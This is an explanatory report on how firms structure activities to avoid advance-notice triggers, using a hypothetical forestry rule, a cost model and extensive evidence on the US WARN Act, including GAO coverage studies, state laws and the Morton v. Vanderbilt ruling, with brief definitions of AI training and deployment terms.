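# How firms avoid advance-notice rules, and what that means for notifying governments of AI deployments

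## What sets off a duty to give notice, and three ways around it

An advance-notice duty legally requires a firm to tell someone, usually a public authority, before it takes a specified action. Governments attach such duties to plant closings, mergers and the building of polluting sites, and some have begun to attach them to the development and release of AI models. The firm normally stays free to act, but the notice gives others time to respond. Workers who hear of a closing can look for new jobs, an inspector can visit a site before construction starts, and a neighbour or a competition authority can object while an objection still makes a difference. The US plant-closing notice law, the WARN Act, exists to give workers "some transition time to adjust", in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989). State and local governments also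 use the warning to prepare services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*.

A duty to give notice applies only when some condition is met, such as the loss of 50 jobs or a merger above a certain value. This condition is the advance-notice trigger. Firms can read it too, and they can often rearrange an activity to avoid the trigger while still getting what they wanted.

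### How notice differs from a licence

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on regulation, describes licensing as a "go or don't go" process that requires formal approval before an activity begins. If the authority doesn't respond, a licence applicant has to wait, whereas a firm that only has to give notice can go ahead once any waiting period has ended.

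In *Licensing as a Tool of Regulation and Governance*, the legal scholar Colin Scott lists what else a licence involves: an application that lets the state choose who may enter, conditions on the holder, powers to monitor, and the threat of revocation, which can put a firm out of business. Scott regards a register of names and contact details as the cheaper tool when the state only wants to know who is doing what and where. The OECD likewise advises governments to keep licences for high-risk activities that could cause irreversible harm and that officials cannot manage once under way.

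The line between notifying an authority and asking its permission is not sharp. Scott points out that an authority can attach so many conditions to a registration that it works as a licence in practice. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, describes some competition-law systems in which firms "notify" an agreement and the authority then clears or exempts it, which is close to asking permission. Rules can also move the other way. The ITU's *Trends in Telecommunication Reform 2016* (2016), from the UN telecoms agency, describes a shift away from separate licences for each technology towards a single authorisation or even a simple notification. This matters for avoidance because a firm deciding whether to give notice considers everything that follows, including any review, conditions and delay.

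Breaches of a notice rule are usually harder to detect than breaches of a licensing rule. An inspector can demand to see a bar's licence, and a bar that has none is breaking the rule. When a firm has sent no notice, officials cannot tell from that alone whether it has broken the rule or has done nothing the rule covers.

### The parts of a trigger

Under a hypothetical rule, any firm that contracts to fell 100 or more trees on one site within 90 days must tell the forestry office when it signs the contract, then wait 30 days before cutting. Diseased trees do not count toward the 100. The fine for failing to give notice is $60,000. This rule has seven parts, which most real triggers share.

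| Part | What it settles | In the tree rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What officials count | Trees felled |
| Threshold | The number at which the duty begins | 100 |
| Unit | Whose total, or which total, they check | One site |
| Time window | The period over which the total runs | 90 days |
| Clock-starting event | When the firm has to speak up | Signing the contract |
| Exemptions | What stays out of the count | Diseased trees |
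| Penalty | What silence can cost | $60,000 |

Small changes in wording can bring a lot of activity under the notice rule or exempt it. If the threshold applied to each firm instead of each site, a company that thins forty small woods every spring would have to give notice. If it covered a year instead of 90 days, so would a company that fells a few dozen trees each season in the same wood.

The economist Joel Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, classifies tax rules in a similar way. Some lines depend only on size, while others depend on who acted, what they did, where and when. These lines create what Slemrod calls notches, points where a tiny change in behaviour causes a jump in what a person owes. Under one US savings credit, a married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim back half of up to $2,000 in retirement savings, but a couple with $30,001 could claim only a fifth, so the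 extra dollar could cost them $600. The hundredth tree is also a notch because it adds only one tree's worth of timber but brings the whole burden of giving notice.

### Splitting, relabelling and timing

Suppose a timber firm wants 180 healthy trees from a single wood.

The firm could fell 90 trees in spring, wait for the 90-day window to close, and fell the other 90 in summer. This is splitting, which means dividing one activity into parts that each stay below the threshold. The firm could also split by place, selling half the woodland to a sister company to create two sites with 90 trees each. Slemrod repeats a similar story from Jerusalem, where the city charged a higher rate of property tax on flats larger than 120 square metres. Some buyers reportedly bought two adjacent flats below the limit and knocked down the wall between them.

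Or the firm could hire a forester who defines tree disease broadly and certifies 85 of the 180 as sick, leaving 95 in the count. This is relabelling, which means describing or classifying an activity so that it falls outside the trigger's definition. Firms sometimes go further and redesign a product to fit a better label. Slemrod recounts that after Indonesia gave motorcycles favourable tax treatment, a three-wheeled motorcycle appeared with benches for up to eight passengers. Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, and a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back soon went on sale.

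The third option is timing, which means moving the date of an activity, or of its measurement, so that the trigger is met late or not at all. The firm keeps the size and description of the job the same. Because the 30 days start when it signs the contract, it arranges crews, lorries and buyers by informal agreement and signs only when everything is ready. The forestry office still gets its 30 days, but it learns of the job months later than it would have. Similarly, when the top US income tax rate rose between 1992 and 1993, Wall Street firms, which had paid about a third of their bonuses at the end of the year and two thirds at the start of the next, reversed those proportions.

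Slemrod has proposed a ranking of how strongly people respond to taxes. The timing of transactions responds most, followed by accounting and other forms of avoidance, and then by real behaviour such as how much people work or save. Slemrod concedes that nobody has explained the ranking satisfactorily, though part of the answer may be that moving a sale by a few days across a year-end changes little else in the seller's life. Responses to notice duties may well follow the same order, since the date is often the easiest thing about a project to change, but this is an inference from tax.

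The categories overlap, of course. Felling in two stages is splitting with the calendar as the tool.

### Avoidance and non-compliance

Everything the timber firm has done so far is avoidance, meaning lawful restructuring that keeps an activity outside a trigger, though there is some doubt about the forester. If the firm had signed a contract for 180 healthy trees, felled them all in one week and told nobody, that would be non-compliance, meaning failure to give notice that the law requires. Inspectors and fines can deal with non-compliance, but an inspector can't fine a firm for two lawful contracts of 90 trees each, so preventing that requires changing the rule.

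A firm below the threshold isn't necessarily avoiding it, since it may only ever have wanted 80 trees. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) offers a usable test for telling the cases apart, though it calls the conduct "avoision" because it falls between avoidance and evasion. The conduct has to comply with the letter of the law, run against the law's purpose, and benefit the firm compared with plain compliance. One of the paper's examples is a 2001 Chrysler vehicle. Chrysler set the distance between its wheels so that it would count as a light truck, a class with easier environmental requirements than passenger cars. But light trucks were subject to an import tax, so Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats and seatbelts, which made them light trucks again.

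What the law allows is not always clear in advance. Slemrod (2007) calls the line between legal tax avoidance and illegal evasion "blurry", and the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, says in *Tax avoidance and tax evasion* that the legality of many schemes becomes clear only after a challenge in court. A forestry office might well persuade a judge that two contracts signed on the same day with the same crew were one job. A firm that restructures therefore still runs some risk of a penalty.

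### When restructuring pays

The usual economic model of compliance treats breaking a rule as a gamble. Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, a survey of environmental enforcement, gives the basic version, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work of 1968. If compliance costs a firm $c$, the chance of detection is $\pi$ and the penalty is $P$, a firm that cares only about expected profit complies if and only if

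$$c \le \pi P.$$

That model has two options, obey or cheat. Restructuring adds another. Let $N$ be the full cost of giving notice, including the delay, the disclosure of plans to rivals or objectors, and whatever duties follow. Let $R$ be the cost of restructuring, and $p$ the chance that the authority spots the restructured activity and successfully argues that it needed notice after all. Restructuring is then cheaper than giving notice when

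$$R + pP < N.$$

Suppose that, for the 180 trees, the 30-day wait costs the firm $8,000, a rival who learns of the plan costs it $3,000, and the replanting scheme that the office demands of everyone who gives notice costs $9,000, so $N$ is $20,000. Felling in two stages means bringing the crew back a second time, for $6,000. The firm puts its chance of losing a dispute over the split at one in ten, which at a $60,000 fine adds another $6,000. Restructuring therefore has an expected cost of $12,000, which is $8,000 less than giving notice. Felling all the trees at once without giving notice has an expected cost of $30,000 if the chance of detection is one in two. The firm would therefore restructure rather than break the rule, and the forestry office would receive no notice.

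The government could get the firm to give notice in several ways. If officials got better at linking the two stages and the chance of a penalty rose from one in ten to three in ten, restructuring would cost $24,000 and the firm would give notice. The break-even chance is a little over 23 per cent. If the chance stayed at one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $140,000 to have the same effect. Alternatively, the office could drop the replanting scheme for firms that give notice, which would cut $N$ to $11,000, and the firm would give notice without any extra enforcement. Firms gain more by avoiding a trigger when it carries more duties. But a regulator may be reluctant to drop the replanting scheme, since the scheme may be the reason it wanted to know about the felling.

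Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2000), in *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration*, point out that the amount of tax avoidance doesn't depend only on people's preferences, because governments have several tools that change it. Fines are the obvious one, but Heyes notes that legislators and courts resist very large penalties, partly because inspectors sometimes accuse innocent firms.

Restructuring also costs some firms more than others. With $N$ at $20,000 and an expected penalty of $6,000, every firm that can restructure for less than $14,000 will do so. A firm that wants 105 trees only has to leave six standing, but one that wants 2,000 would need 21 separate fellings and will probably notify the forestry office instead. Avoidance should therefore be most common for projects just above a threshold and rarer for larger ones, unless big projects happen to be easy to divide.

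The inequality is crude, and some of its terms are not really fixed, since a firm can spend money to lower its chance of detection. Heyes gives the example of US plants that inspectors must first examine from outside the fence with remote sensors. If the sensors get less accurate with distance, a plant can make itself harder to inspect by buying more land. The model also leaves out reputation and risk aversion, both of which would push a cautious firm towards giving notice. Official figures may not show how well the model fits. Heyes warns that when an agency reports that 70 per cent of firms comply, it means only that inspectors have not established a breach at those firms.

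### The AI terms

Rules about AI have the same seven parts, but the things they count are less familiar. Developers train an AI model by running very large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple processing units, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units (the "weights") to reduce errors in the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides this work into two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad base of information and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, such as a large set of radiological images for a model that will help read scans. The most capable general-purpose models of their time are called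 frontier models, though each law defines them in its own way.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed.) The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the expert assessment on the law blog Inside Privacy. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips running continuously would take about twelve days.

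A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find security holes in software or give useful help with a biological weapon. Developers run many of these tests before releasing a model. The results are a less reliable measure than a count of trees because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, performance on these tests does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world.

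Deployment means making a model available for use. It can be external, through a public chatbot or a paid connection for other companies' software, or internal, when the developer's own staff use the model in their work. Outsiders know little about internal use, and laws differ on whether it counts as deployment. Release, a narrower term, means giving others access to the model itself, either by letting them download the weights or by letting them send it requests over the internet. Developers keep fine-tuning a model after release and connecting it to new tools and data, so the model customers use in December may differ considerably from the one that went on sale in June under the same name.

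## The US plant-closing notice law: what it counts and how much it catches

Economists and government auditors have studied the WARN Act for more than thirty years, so the evidence on how many closings and layoffs its trigger catches is unusually good. Members of Congress first introduced a plant-closing notice bill in 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Act became law only in 1988, without President Reagan's signature, and took effect in February 1989. It was a compromise between workers and towns that wanted notice and businesses that feared the cost of giving it, which probably explains why the trigger has so many conditions.

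### Who owes notice, and for what

The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act covers any business with 100 or more employees, not counting part-timers, or with 100 or more employees of any kind who together work at least 4,000 hours a week, not counting overtime. The Act treats as part-time anyone who averages fewer than 20 hours a week or has worked for the firm for fewer than six of the past twelve months, even at full hours. According to *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, employers with 100 or more full-time workers made up less than 2 per cent of all employers but employed 64 per cent of the labour force.

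The next condition is that the job losses happen at a single site. The Code of Federal Regulations treats a campus, or two buildings across the street from each other, as one site. Warehouses some distance apart can also be one site if the employer regularly rotates the same staff between them. Two assembly plants on opposite sides of a town are separate sites if they employ different workers. Employers don't have to add up losses across sites, so a firm can cut 40 jobs at each of ten unconnected plants, 400 in total, without having to give notice.

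A layoff counts as an "employment loss" if it lasts more than six months, and a cut in hours counts if it exceeds 50 per cent in every month of a six-month period. Dismissals for misconduct, resignations and retirements do not count.

The number of losses that triggers notice depends on whether the employer is shutting something down. A plant closing is the shutdown of a site, or of a "facility or operating unit" within it, that costs 50 or more employees their jobs within 30 days. Any other reduction is a mass layoff, and it triggers notice only if, within 30 days, it costs at least 500 employees their jobs, or at least 50 who make up at least 33 per cent of the site's workforce. GAO calls this percentage test the one-third rule. Part-timers don't count towards any of these numbers, although they are entitled to notice when it is due. For a site with $E$ full-time employees, the number of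 layoffs that triggers notice is therefore

$$T(E) = \min\{500,\ \max(50,\ 0.33E)\}.$$

| Full-time employees at the site | Job losses that trigger notice in a layoff | Job losses that trigger notice in a closing |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 66 | 50 |
| 900 | 297 | 50 |
| 1,700 | 500 | 50 |

The owner of a factory with 200 full-time employees could cut 60 jobs there in one month, spread across every department, without giving notice. The owner has more than 100 employees, the losses all fall at one site within 30 days, and they exceed the 50-job minimum. But they amount to only 30 per cent of the factory's workforce, and notice would be due only at 33 per cent, or 66 jobs.

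The answer changes if the 60 workers were the whole paint shop. The regulations define an operating unit as a distinct product, operation or work function within the site. Shutting one down counts as a plant closing, and the percentage test doesn't apply to plant closings. If the paint shop has effectively stopped work, it has shut down even if two people stay on to look after the equipment. So whether the 60 workers get two months' notice can depend on whether the paint shop is a distinct unit or just part of the production line.

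### Sixty days' notice and the exceptions

An employer that meets these conditions must give written notice at least 60 days before the first job ends. The notice goes to the workers' union or, if there is none, to each affected worker. It also goes to the local government's chief elected official and the state's dislocated worker unit, which helps people who are losing their jobs. To decide whether notice is due, the employer looks 30 days ahead and 30 days back for other job losses at the site. A further rule can add together smaller cuts made within 90 days.

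Three exceptions allow shorter notice. The "faltering company" exception applies if the employer was seeking money or business that would have kept the plant open, and reasonably believed that news of a possible closing would scare off the lender or customer. It covers closings but not layoffs. The "unforeseeable business circumstances" exception covers shocks such as a main client's sudden cancellation of a large contract, and GAO found that employers used it more than any other. The third covers natural disasters. In each case the employer has to prove that the exception applies, give as much notice as it can, and briefly explain why the notice is late.

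The law requires no notice when a temporary project ends, provided the workers knew when they were hired that the job was temporary. It also exempts most job losses caused by strikes and lockouts.

### Enforcement by private lawsuit

No public agency enforces the Act. The Department of Labor writes the regulations but has no legal standing in enforcement cases, so workers, their unions or local governments have to sue in federal court. The court cannot stop the closing, but it can order back pay and benefits for each day of missing notice, up to 60 days and never more than half the days the worker had been employed. The employer can deduct wages it paid during that period. Local governments can win up to $500 a day, but an employer avoids that penalty by paying its workers what it owes them within three weeks.

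These remedies are weak. Suppose a firm abruptly decides to close a plant with 100 workers who each earn $200 a day, and has no use for their work after today. The 60-day notice period contains about 42 working days, so keeping everyone on for it costs $840,000. As of 2003, most federal appeals courts that had ruled on the question counted back pay in working days, which makes the maximum award for lost wages $840,000 as well. If the firm thinks workers have a one-in-three chance of suing and winning, closing without notice has an expected cost of $280,000. One appeals court counted calendar days, which raises the maximum award to $1.2 million. Under that rule, the firm would save money by closing without notice only if its chance of losing were below 70 per cent. Benefits and legal fees add to the bill under either rule. A firm that plans its closing months ahead can give notice at little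 cost, because its workers are still producing something during the notice period.

Few workers sued in the early years. In *Dislocated Workers*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, GAO director Morra (1993) counted 66 lawsuits by December 1992, almost four years after the Act took effect. Lawyers told GAO that the expense deterred workers, and local officials worried that suing an employer would make their town look hostile to business. Morra suggested that Congress consider letting the Department of Labor enforce the Act. According to the web page for GAO's full report, *Dislocated Workers* (1993), Congress has not acted on the suggestion.

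### How many job losses the trigger catches

GAO has measured the Act's coverage twice, both times with data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 2001 data included events in which at least 50 people who had worked at the same establishment claimed unemployment insurance within five weeks and the job losses lasted more than 30 days. GAO started with these events and removed the ones that seemed to fall outside the Act.

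The 1993 study started with 1,412 layoffs of 50 or more workers in 11 states in 1990. It set aside 762 because the employer had fewer than 100 workers, its size was unknown, or the work was seasonal. Of the remaining 650, the one-third rule excluded 317 and other exemptions excluded 98, which left 235 that appeared to need notice. The 415 exclusions are 64 per cent of the 650, which is the study's best-known figure for the share of major layoffs that were exempt. A published summary of GAO's report attributes all of the 64 per cent to the one-third rule, but according to the figures in Morra's testimony, the rule accounts for about three quarters of it. Large layoffs could also be exempt. One manufacturer laid off 475 of its 1,700 workers and owed no notice, because 475 is below both 500 and a third of the workforce.

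The 2003 study covered the whole country and every large layoff and closing recorded in 2001.

| Events in 2001 | Mass layoffs | Plant closings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events affecting 50 or more workers | 7,097 | 1,253 | 8,350 |
| Employer's size unknown | 1,070 | 50 | 1,120 |
| Fewer than 100 workers | 206 | 159 | 365 |
| Not privately owned | 125 | 1 | 126 |
| Below the one-third rule | 3,210 | – | 3,210 |
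| Seasonal work, finished contracts, strikes and other exemptions | 1,538 | 17 | 1,555 |
| Apparently covered | 948 | 1,026 | 1,974 |

The Act appeared to cover 24 per cent of events, including 82 per cent of closings but only 13 per cent of layoffs. Covered events tended to be larger, so they accounted for about 661,000, or 38 per cent, of the 1.75 million workers who lost jobs in these closings and layoffs. Layoffs that fell short of the one-third rule affected another 415,000 workers. The 24 per cent may be slightly low, since some of the 1,120 employers of unknown size must have had more than 100 workers. Without those employers' events, the figure is 27 per cent.

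The two studies' figures for the share of layoffs covered, 36 per cent in the earlier and 13 per cent in the later, aren't directly comparable, because the earlier figure leaves out small employers and seasonal work and the later one doesn't. Of all 1,606 layoffs and closings in the 1990 data, 384 appeared to be covered, or 24 per cent, the same share as in the later study.

Employers often gave no notice even when the Act seemed to require it. In the 1990 data, which cover 11 states, 149 closings appeared to be covered, and 54 per cent of them, about 80, had no notice on file with the state. That is more than the number of lawsuits GAO knew of nationwide over nearly four years. For 2001, GAO collected notices from the states and matched them to events by the employer's name and state. It found a notice for 717 of the 1,974 covered events, or 36 per cent, with a higher share for closings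 (46 per cent) than for layoffs (26 per cent). About two thirds of the notices in a national sample gave the full 60 days, and 7 per cent arrived after the event.

### Did the Act produce more notice?

Even with low compliance, the Act could have led employers to give more notice than they did before 1989, when notice was mostly voluntary. In *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, Addison and Blackburn (1994) tested this by comparing workers who lost jobs in 1983–88 with those who lost them in 1989–91. They used the Displaced Worker Survey, in which the government asks people who have lost a job whether they had written notice and how much. They concluded that the Act had at most a small effect, partly because its firm-size and layoff thresholds excluded so many workers.

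GAO reached the opposite conclusion in its 1993 report, that employers had become more likely to give 60 days' notice. But GAO compared employers that had large layoffs or closings in 1990 with establishments it had surveyed before the Act, whereas Addison and Blackburn's survey covered displaced workers generally, including many from small firms that owed no notice. A change among large employers could easily go undetected in that wider group.

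Thirty years later, the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (2024), by Bruce Fallick, Dylan Jacobs and Pawel Krolikowski, used the same survey with data up to 2022 and a sample of about 45,000 displaced workers. The share with at least 30 days' written notice rose from about 9 per cent among those who lost jobs in 1990–91 to about 20 per cent among those who lost them in 1992–93, and has stayed near that level since. Addison and Blackburn's data stopped just before this rise, so both studies can be right about the years they cover.

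It is harder to explain why a law that took effect in 1989 had no visible result until 1992. The thresholds can't be the reason, because they were the same before and after the jump. Fallick and his co-authors suspect that employers took time to learn about the Act and to believe that anyone would enforce it. They note that a third of the employers GAO surveyed were unclear about the rules or unaware of them, and that the number of lawsuits began to rise in 1991. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. They also point out that the jump happened in every region at about the same time, as one would expect from a federal law, but another nationwide change in those years could have produced the same pattern. A better test would compare covered and uncovered workers, but the survey of workers doesn't directly show which are which.

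### Evidence from state laws

Several states have since passed their own notice laws, often called mini-WARN Acts. These allow a better comparison because only some states adopted them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study found no convincing rise in the share of workers with notice in three large states that had such laws, including Illinois, which lowered the firm size that triggers notice in 2005. The length of notice did change, however. When New York raised its requirement from 60 days to 90 in February 2009, the median notice filed there rose from close to 60 days to close to 90, while Illinois, which kept 60 days, saw no such rise. Because the New York result covers only filed notices, it shows that firms that give notice will give it earlier when the law requires it, but not that firms that had been giving no notice began to do so.

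Malik and Rabier (2025), in *A Word of WARN-ing*, did find that state notice laws raised workers' chance of getting at least 30 days' written notice, by about 4 percentage points. They studied 17,086 workers who lost jobs between 1993 and 2019, comparing seven states that adopted notice laws in that period with states that never did, and controlling for workers' characteristics, occupations and local economic conditions. The gain was nearly 7 points in states whose laws reached firms with fewer than 75 employees. In the other adopting states it was about half that and not statistically significant. States that dropped the one-third rule also appeared to gain more than states that kept it, though this evidence is weaker.

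These two studies disagree less than they seem to. The Cleveland sample averages about 2,500 displaced workers per survey, so a state with a tenth of them has about 250. If 20 per cent of them report notice, the margin of error is roughly five points either way, enough to hide a four-point gain. According to the Cleveland study, its figures for single states are imprecise and the laws extended coverage only modestly. Malik and Rabier pooled seven states, including Iowa and Vermont, which have low size thresholds and no one-third rule but too few survey respondents to study individually.

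In states that kept the one-third rule, they mostly left out workers who lost jobs in layoffs and kept those from plant closings, because many of the layoffs would have been exempt. They acknowledge that including the laid-off workers would weaken the estimated effect. The 4-point estimate is therefore closer to the effect on workers a law was likely to cover than on everyone who lost a job. If the exclusion applied only to the years after a law took effect, it would also exaggerate the gain, since employers give notice of closings more often than of layoffs.

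Malik and Rabier found that laws giving workers no right to sue were associated with a gain of about 8 points in lengthy notice, compared with about 2 for laws that included that right. This is puzzling if private lawsuits are what make these laws work. They suggest that the states without the right to sue (Iowa, Vermont and Illinois) had broader coverage in other ways, or may have left it out because they meant to enforce the law themselves. Seven states are too few to separate these explanations.

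### What a missing notice can and cannot show

In 2001, employers appeared to owe notice for 1,257 events that had no matching notice on file. This number doesn't measure how often firms avoid the Act, because a firm that stays below the trigger doesn't owe notice and isn't counted. A layoff kept just under a third of the workforce would be among the 3,210 that the one-third rule excluded, and one kept below 50 people would probably not appear in the data.

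The 1,257 also include events for which no notice was due or a notice did exist. GAO could not contact the employers, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had promised them confidentiality, so it could only say that an event "appeared" to be covered. The Bureau counted layoffs that lasted more than 30 days, but the Act counts only those longer than six months, and GAO's list of exclusions doesn't mention the layoffs in between. Some states had lost or destroyed notices. Matching by name would also miss notices filed under a parent company's name.

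Some employers owed notice and didn't know it. Officials in 36 states reported thousands of enquiries a year about the Act, many from employers asking whether it applied to them. GAO reviewed 68 court decisions from 1998 to 2002 and found that the layoff thresholds were the most common subject of dispute. Employers may have given notice less often for layoffs than for closings partly because the layoff test is more complicated and confused them. But overcounting short layoffs would produce the same gap.

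Other employers knew about the duty and avoided it. Some paid workers for the 60 days instead of warning them, and some asked workers to sign away their rights under the Act, sometimes in exchange for severance pay. The Department of Labor says the Act does not recognise pay in place of notice, but wages that a firm pays for the period reduce what it owes in court, and courts have upheld the waivers. The workers may be no worse off, but the state gets no notice and is less likely to reach them with help before they leave. A notice duty does little for the public authority it was also meant to inform if a firm can settle privately with the people who hold the right to sue.

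The remaining possibility is deliberate breach, in which a firm knows the rule but gives no notice, betting that nobody will sue. Nobody knows how many of the 1,257 this describes.

Many employers gave notice when they apparently didn't have to. States sent GAO 5,349 notices for 2001, and 4,632 of them matched no covered event. Some of these were from other years or outside the Act, because several states' records couldn't separate them, but GAO took the total as a sign that employers in doubt were following the official advice to give notice anyway. Giving notice usually costs little. In the 1993 survey, 61 per cent of employers that had given notice put the cost at under $500, although 29 per cent reported a fall in productivity afterwards. Of the 23 notice-giving employers that GAO interviewed for the 2003 report, 17 said some workers had left early, but only two called this a hardship.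 Two had experienced sabotage. These figures come only from employers that chose to give notice, so they probably leave out the ones that feared it most.

GAO's only evidence of deliberate avoidance came from lawyers, who said that some employers manipulated their numbers to stay under the one-third rule or spread layoffs over time. Better evidence would be many layoffs at 31 or 32 per cent of the workforce and few just above 33, but GAO reported only that 3,210 layoffs fell short of the rule, not how large they were.

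## Staged layoffs, moved dates and relabelled job losses

Lawyers told GAO that some employers spread their layoffs over time, a tactic Congress had foreseen. If the WARN Act counted job losses only within 30-day periods, an employer could cut 49 people every 31 days and never give notice. The Act therefore contains an aggregation rule, which adds separate rounds of job losses together when checking them against a threshold.

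### The 90-day rule

Under the U.S. Code's *Notice required before plant closings and mass layoffs* (2021), two or more groups of job losses at a single site, each too small to require notice alone, count as one plant closing or mass layoff if together they exceed the minimum within any 90-day period. This does not apply if the employer demonstrates that the losses came from "separate and distinct actions and causes" and were not an attempt to evade the Act.

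Suppose a firm has 140 full-time workers at one site, where a layoff requires notice once it reaches 50 jobs. The firm wants to cut 60 jobs during 2026 in three rounds of 20, spread across departments.

| Version | First round | Second round | Third round | Most losses that count in any 90 days | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 2 March | 15 April | 20 May | 60 | Yes |
| Last round delayed | 2 March | 15 April | 5 June | 40 | No |
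| Second round has its own cause | 2 March | 15 April | 20 May | 40 | No, if the firm can prove it |

Under the original plan, the third round comes 79 days after the first, so all three are counted together. The firm must give notice 60 days before its first dismissal, by 1 January, and the later groups are also entitled to a full 60 days. If the firm delays the last round by 16 days, no 90-day period includes more than 40 dismissals and it owes nobody notice. In the last row, the firm dismissed the April group because a customer cancelled a contract that only those 20 people worked on, while the March and May rounds were part of a cost-cutting plan.

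Under the Code of Federal Regulations, employers have to check 90 days ahead and 90 days back. Looking back can show that an employer has already missed a required notice. If the firm had planned only two rounds and decided on the third in late April, the March group would turn out to have been entitled to notice in January. The causes test protects the employer if something new prompted the third round. A firm that cuts staff three times because its orders keep falling would probably fail the test. The employer bears the burden of proof, which makes sense because it knows why it made each cut and the workers usually don't.

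The rule also has a gap, because it adds up only groups that are each below the minimum. If a firm gave proper notice of a round of 60 layoffs and dismissed another 30 people 40 days later, the wording would not require it to add the 30 to the 60, so it could dismiss the 30 without notice.

### Morton v. Vanderbilt University

In 2013 Vanderbilt University, in Tennessee, cut jobs in two large rounds. It dismissed 194 people on 1 July, and on 17 September it told another 279 by letter that their positions would end in 60 days, on 16 November. The layoffs needed to reach 500 people to require notice, and neither round did. The July group sued, arguing that the two rounds should be counted together. The rounds add up to only 473, but both sides agreed that the total for the period, presumably with some smaller losses, would reach 500 if the September group had lost their jobs on the day of the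 letter. The case therefore depended on whether they lost their jobs that day, 78 days after the July dismissals and inside the 90-day window for combining layoffs, or on 16 November, 138 days after the dismissals.

The September group had good reason to think their jobs were over when the letter came. Managers told them to collect their belongings and hand back their badges, laptops and phones. The workers met a career counsellor and then had to leave the campus, and those without transport got a prepaid taxi voucher. Vanderbilt deactivated most of their email accounts and told them not to come back, even to socialise. But it kept paying their wages and benefits for the 60 days, even if they found another job.

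The trial court decided that these people had lost their jobs in September, so the July group should have had notice. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *Morton v. The Vanderbilt University* (2016). The Act doesn't define "termination", so the court adopted the Department of Labor's reading, a permanent end to the employment relationship. Someone who still draws wages and accrues benefits has not been terminated in this sense, and in Tennessee could not claim unemployment benefit either. The judges added that employers don't have to give people work during a notice period. They thought it would make little sense for the outcome to depend on whether Vanderbilt had made the 279 sit in an empty room for two months.

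The July group also argued that Vanderbilt had manipulated the dates and numbers to evade the Act. The court answered that there is "nothing illegal about an employer spacing out layoffs" so that some fall beyond the 90 days, and that judges should not lengthen a period Congress had fixed. On this reading, an employer's motive matters only for cuts made within 90 days of each other. The Act's words about evasion limit the excuse an employer can offer for those cuts, but don't stop it from delaying others until day 91.

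Vanderbilt could have spent less. It paid 279 people for two months without work, and gave them and the state of Tennessee full notice. If it had instead kept them at work for another 12 days and dismissed them without warning on 29 September, that round would also have fallen outside the July window, and 279 job losses is well below the threshold of 500. The ruling binds federal courts in only four states, though another appeals court had taken the same view of paid leave in 2007. Employers in those states can keep two rounds from being counted together by waiting at least 31 days after the first and then giving the second group 60 days' notice, so that the second group's jobs end at least 91 days after the first group's.

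### Pay in place of notice

Vanderbilt's paid leave looks a lot like pay in place of notice, since either way the workers stay at home with about the same money. With pay in place of notice, an employer dismisses people at once and pays them 60 days' wages. The July group claimed that Vanderbilt had done this, but the Sixth Circuit disagreed because the September letters gave notice before the jobs ended and the pay was in addition to that notice. A job loss enters the 90-day sum on the day the job ends, which is 60 days later with notice and paid leave than with pay in place of notice.

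Under the U.S. Code, an employer can deduct from what it owes for missing notice not only wages but also any "voluntary and unconditional" payment that it had no legal obligation to make. Suppose two firms dismiss staff without warning and each pays every worker $12,000, equal to 60 days' wages. The first firm volunteered the money, so it owes no further back pay. The second had promised it as severance in its employment contracts, so it still owes each worker another $12,000. A court may also reduce the award if the employer proves that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was within the law.

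This can suit a firm that wants secrecy. The firm loses the two months of work staff would have done under notice, but rivals and customers learn of the cuts only after they have happened.

### Do more small layoffs mean more splitting?

*Morton* shows that employers can lawfully space out layoffs, but a single case can't show how often they do. The most quoted figure comes from *Worklife Trends 2026* (2025), by economists at the employer-review site Glassdoor, which found that layoffs of fewer than 50 people rose from 38 per cent of layoff notices in 2015 to 51 per cent in 2025. HR Dive, a trade publication, pointed out that 50 is the federal cut-off, which suggests that employers are cutting jobs in small batches to stay under it.

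The data fit that story badly because they include only layoffs that employers reported. Glassdoor used notices that the website layoffdata.com had collected from January 2015 to September 2025, leaving out closures. A firm that split a layoff of 90 into two of 45 and owed no notice would normally not appear. Glassdoor recognises this and concludes that its figures probably understate the growth of small layoffs. That may be right, but the 51 per cent still consists largely of firms that gave notice rather than avoiding it.

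Small layoffs appear in the notices for several reasons. Some states set lower thresholds than the federal Act. New York's law can require notice for as few as 25 job losses. It covers firms with 50 or more full-time employees in the state, according to *New York Warn Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025). GAO found that employers also give notice voluntarily when they are unsure whether the law requires it. Small rounds can also require notice under the 90-day rule.

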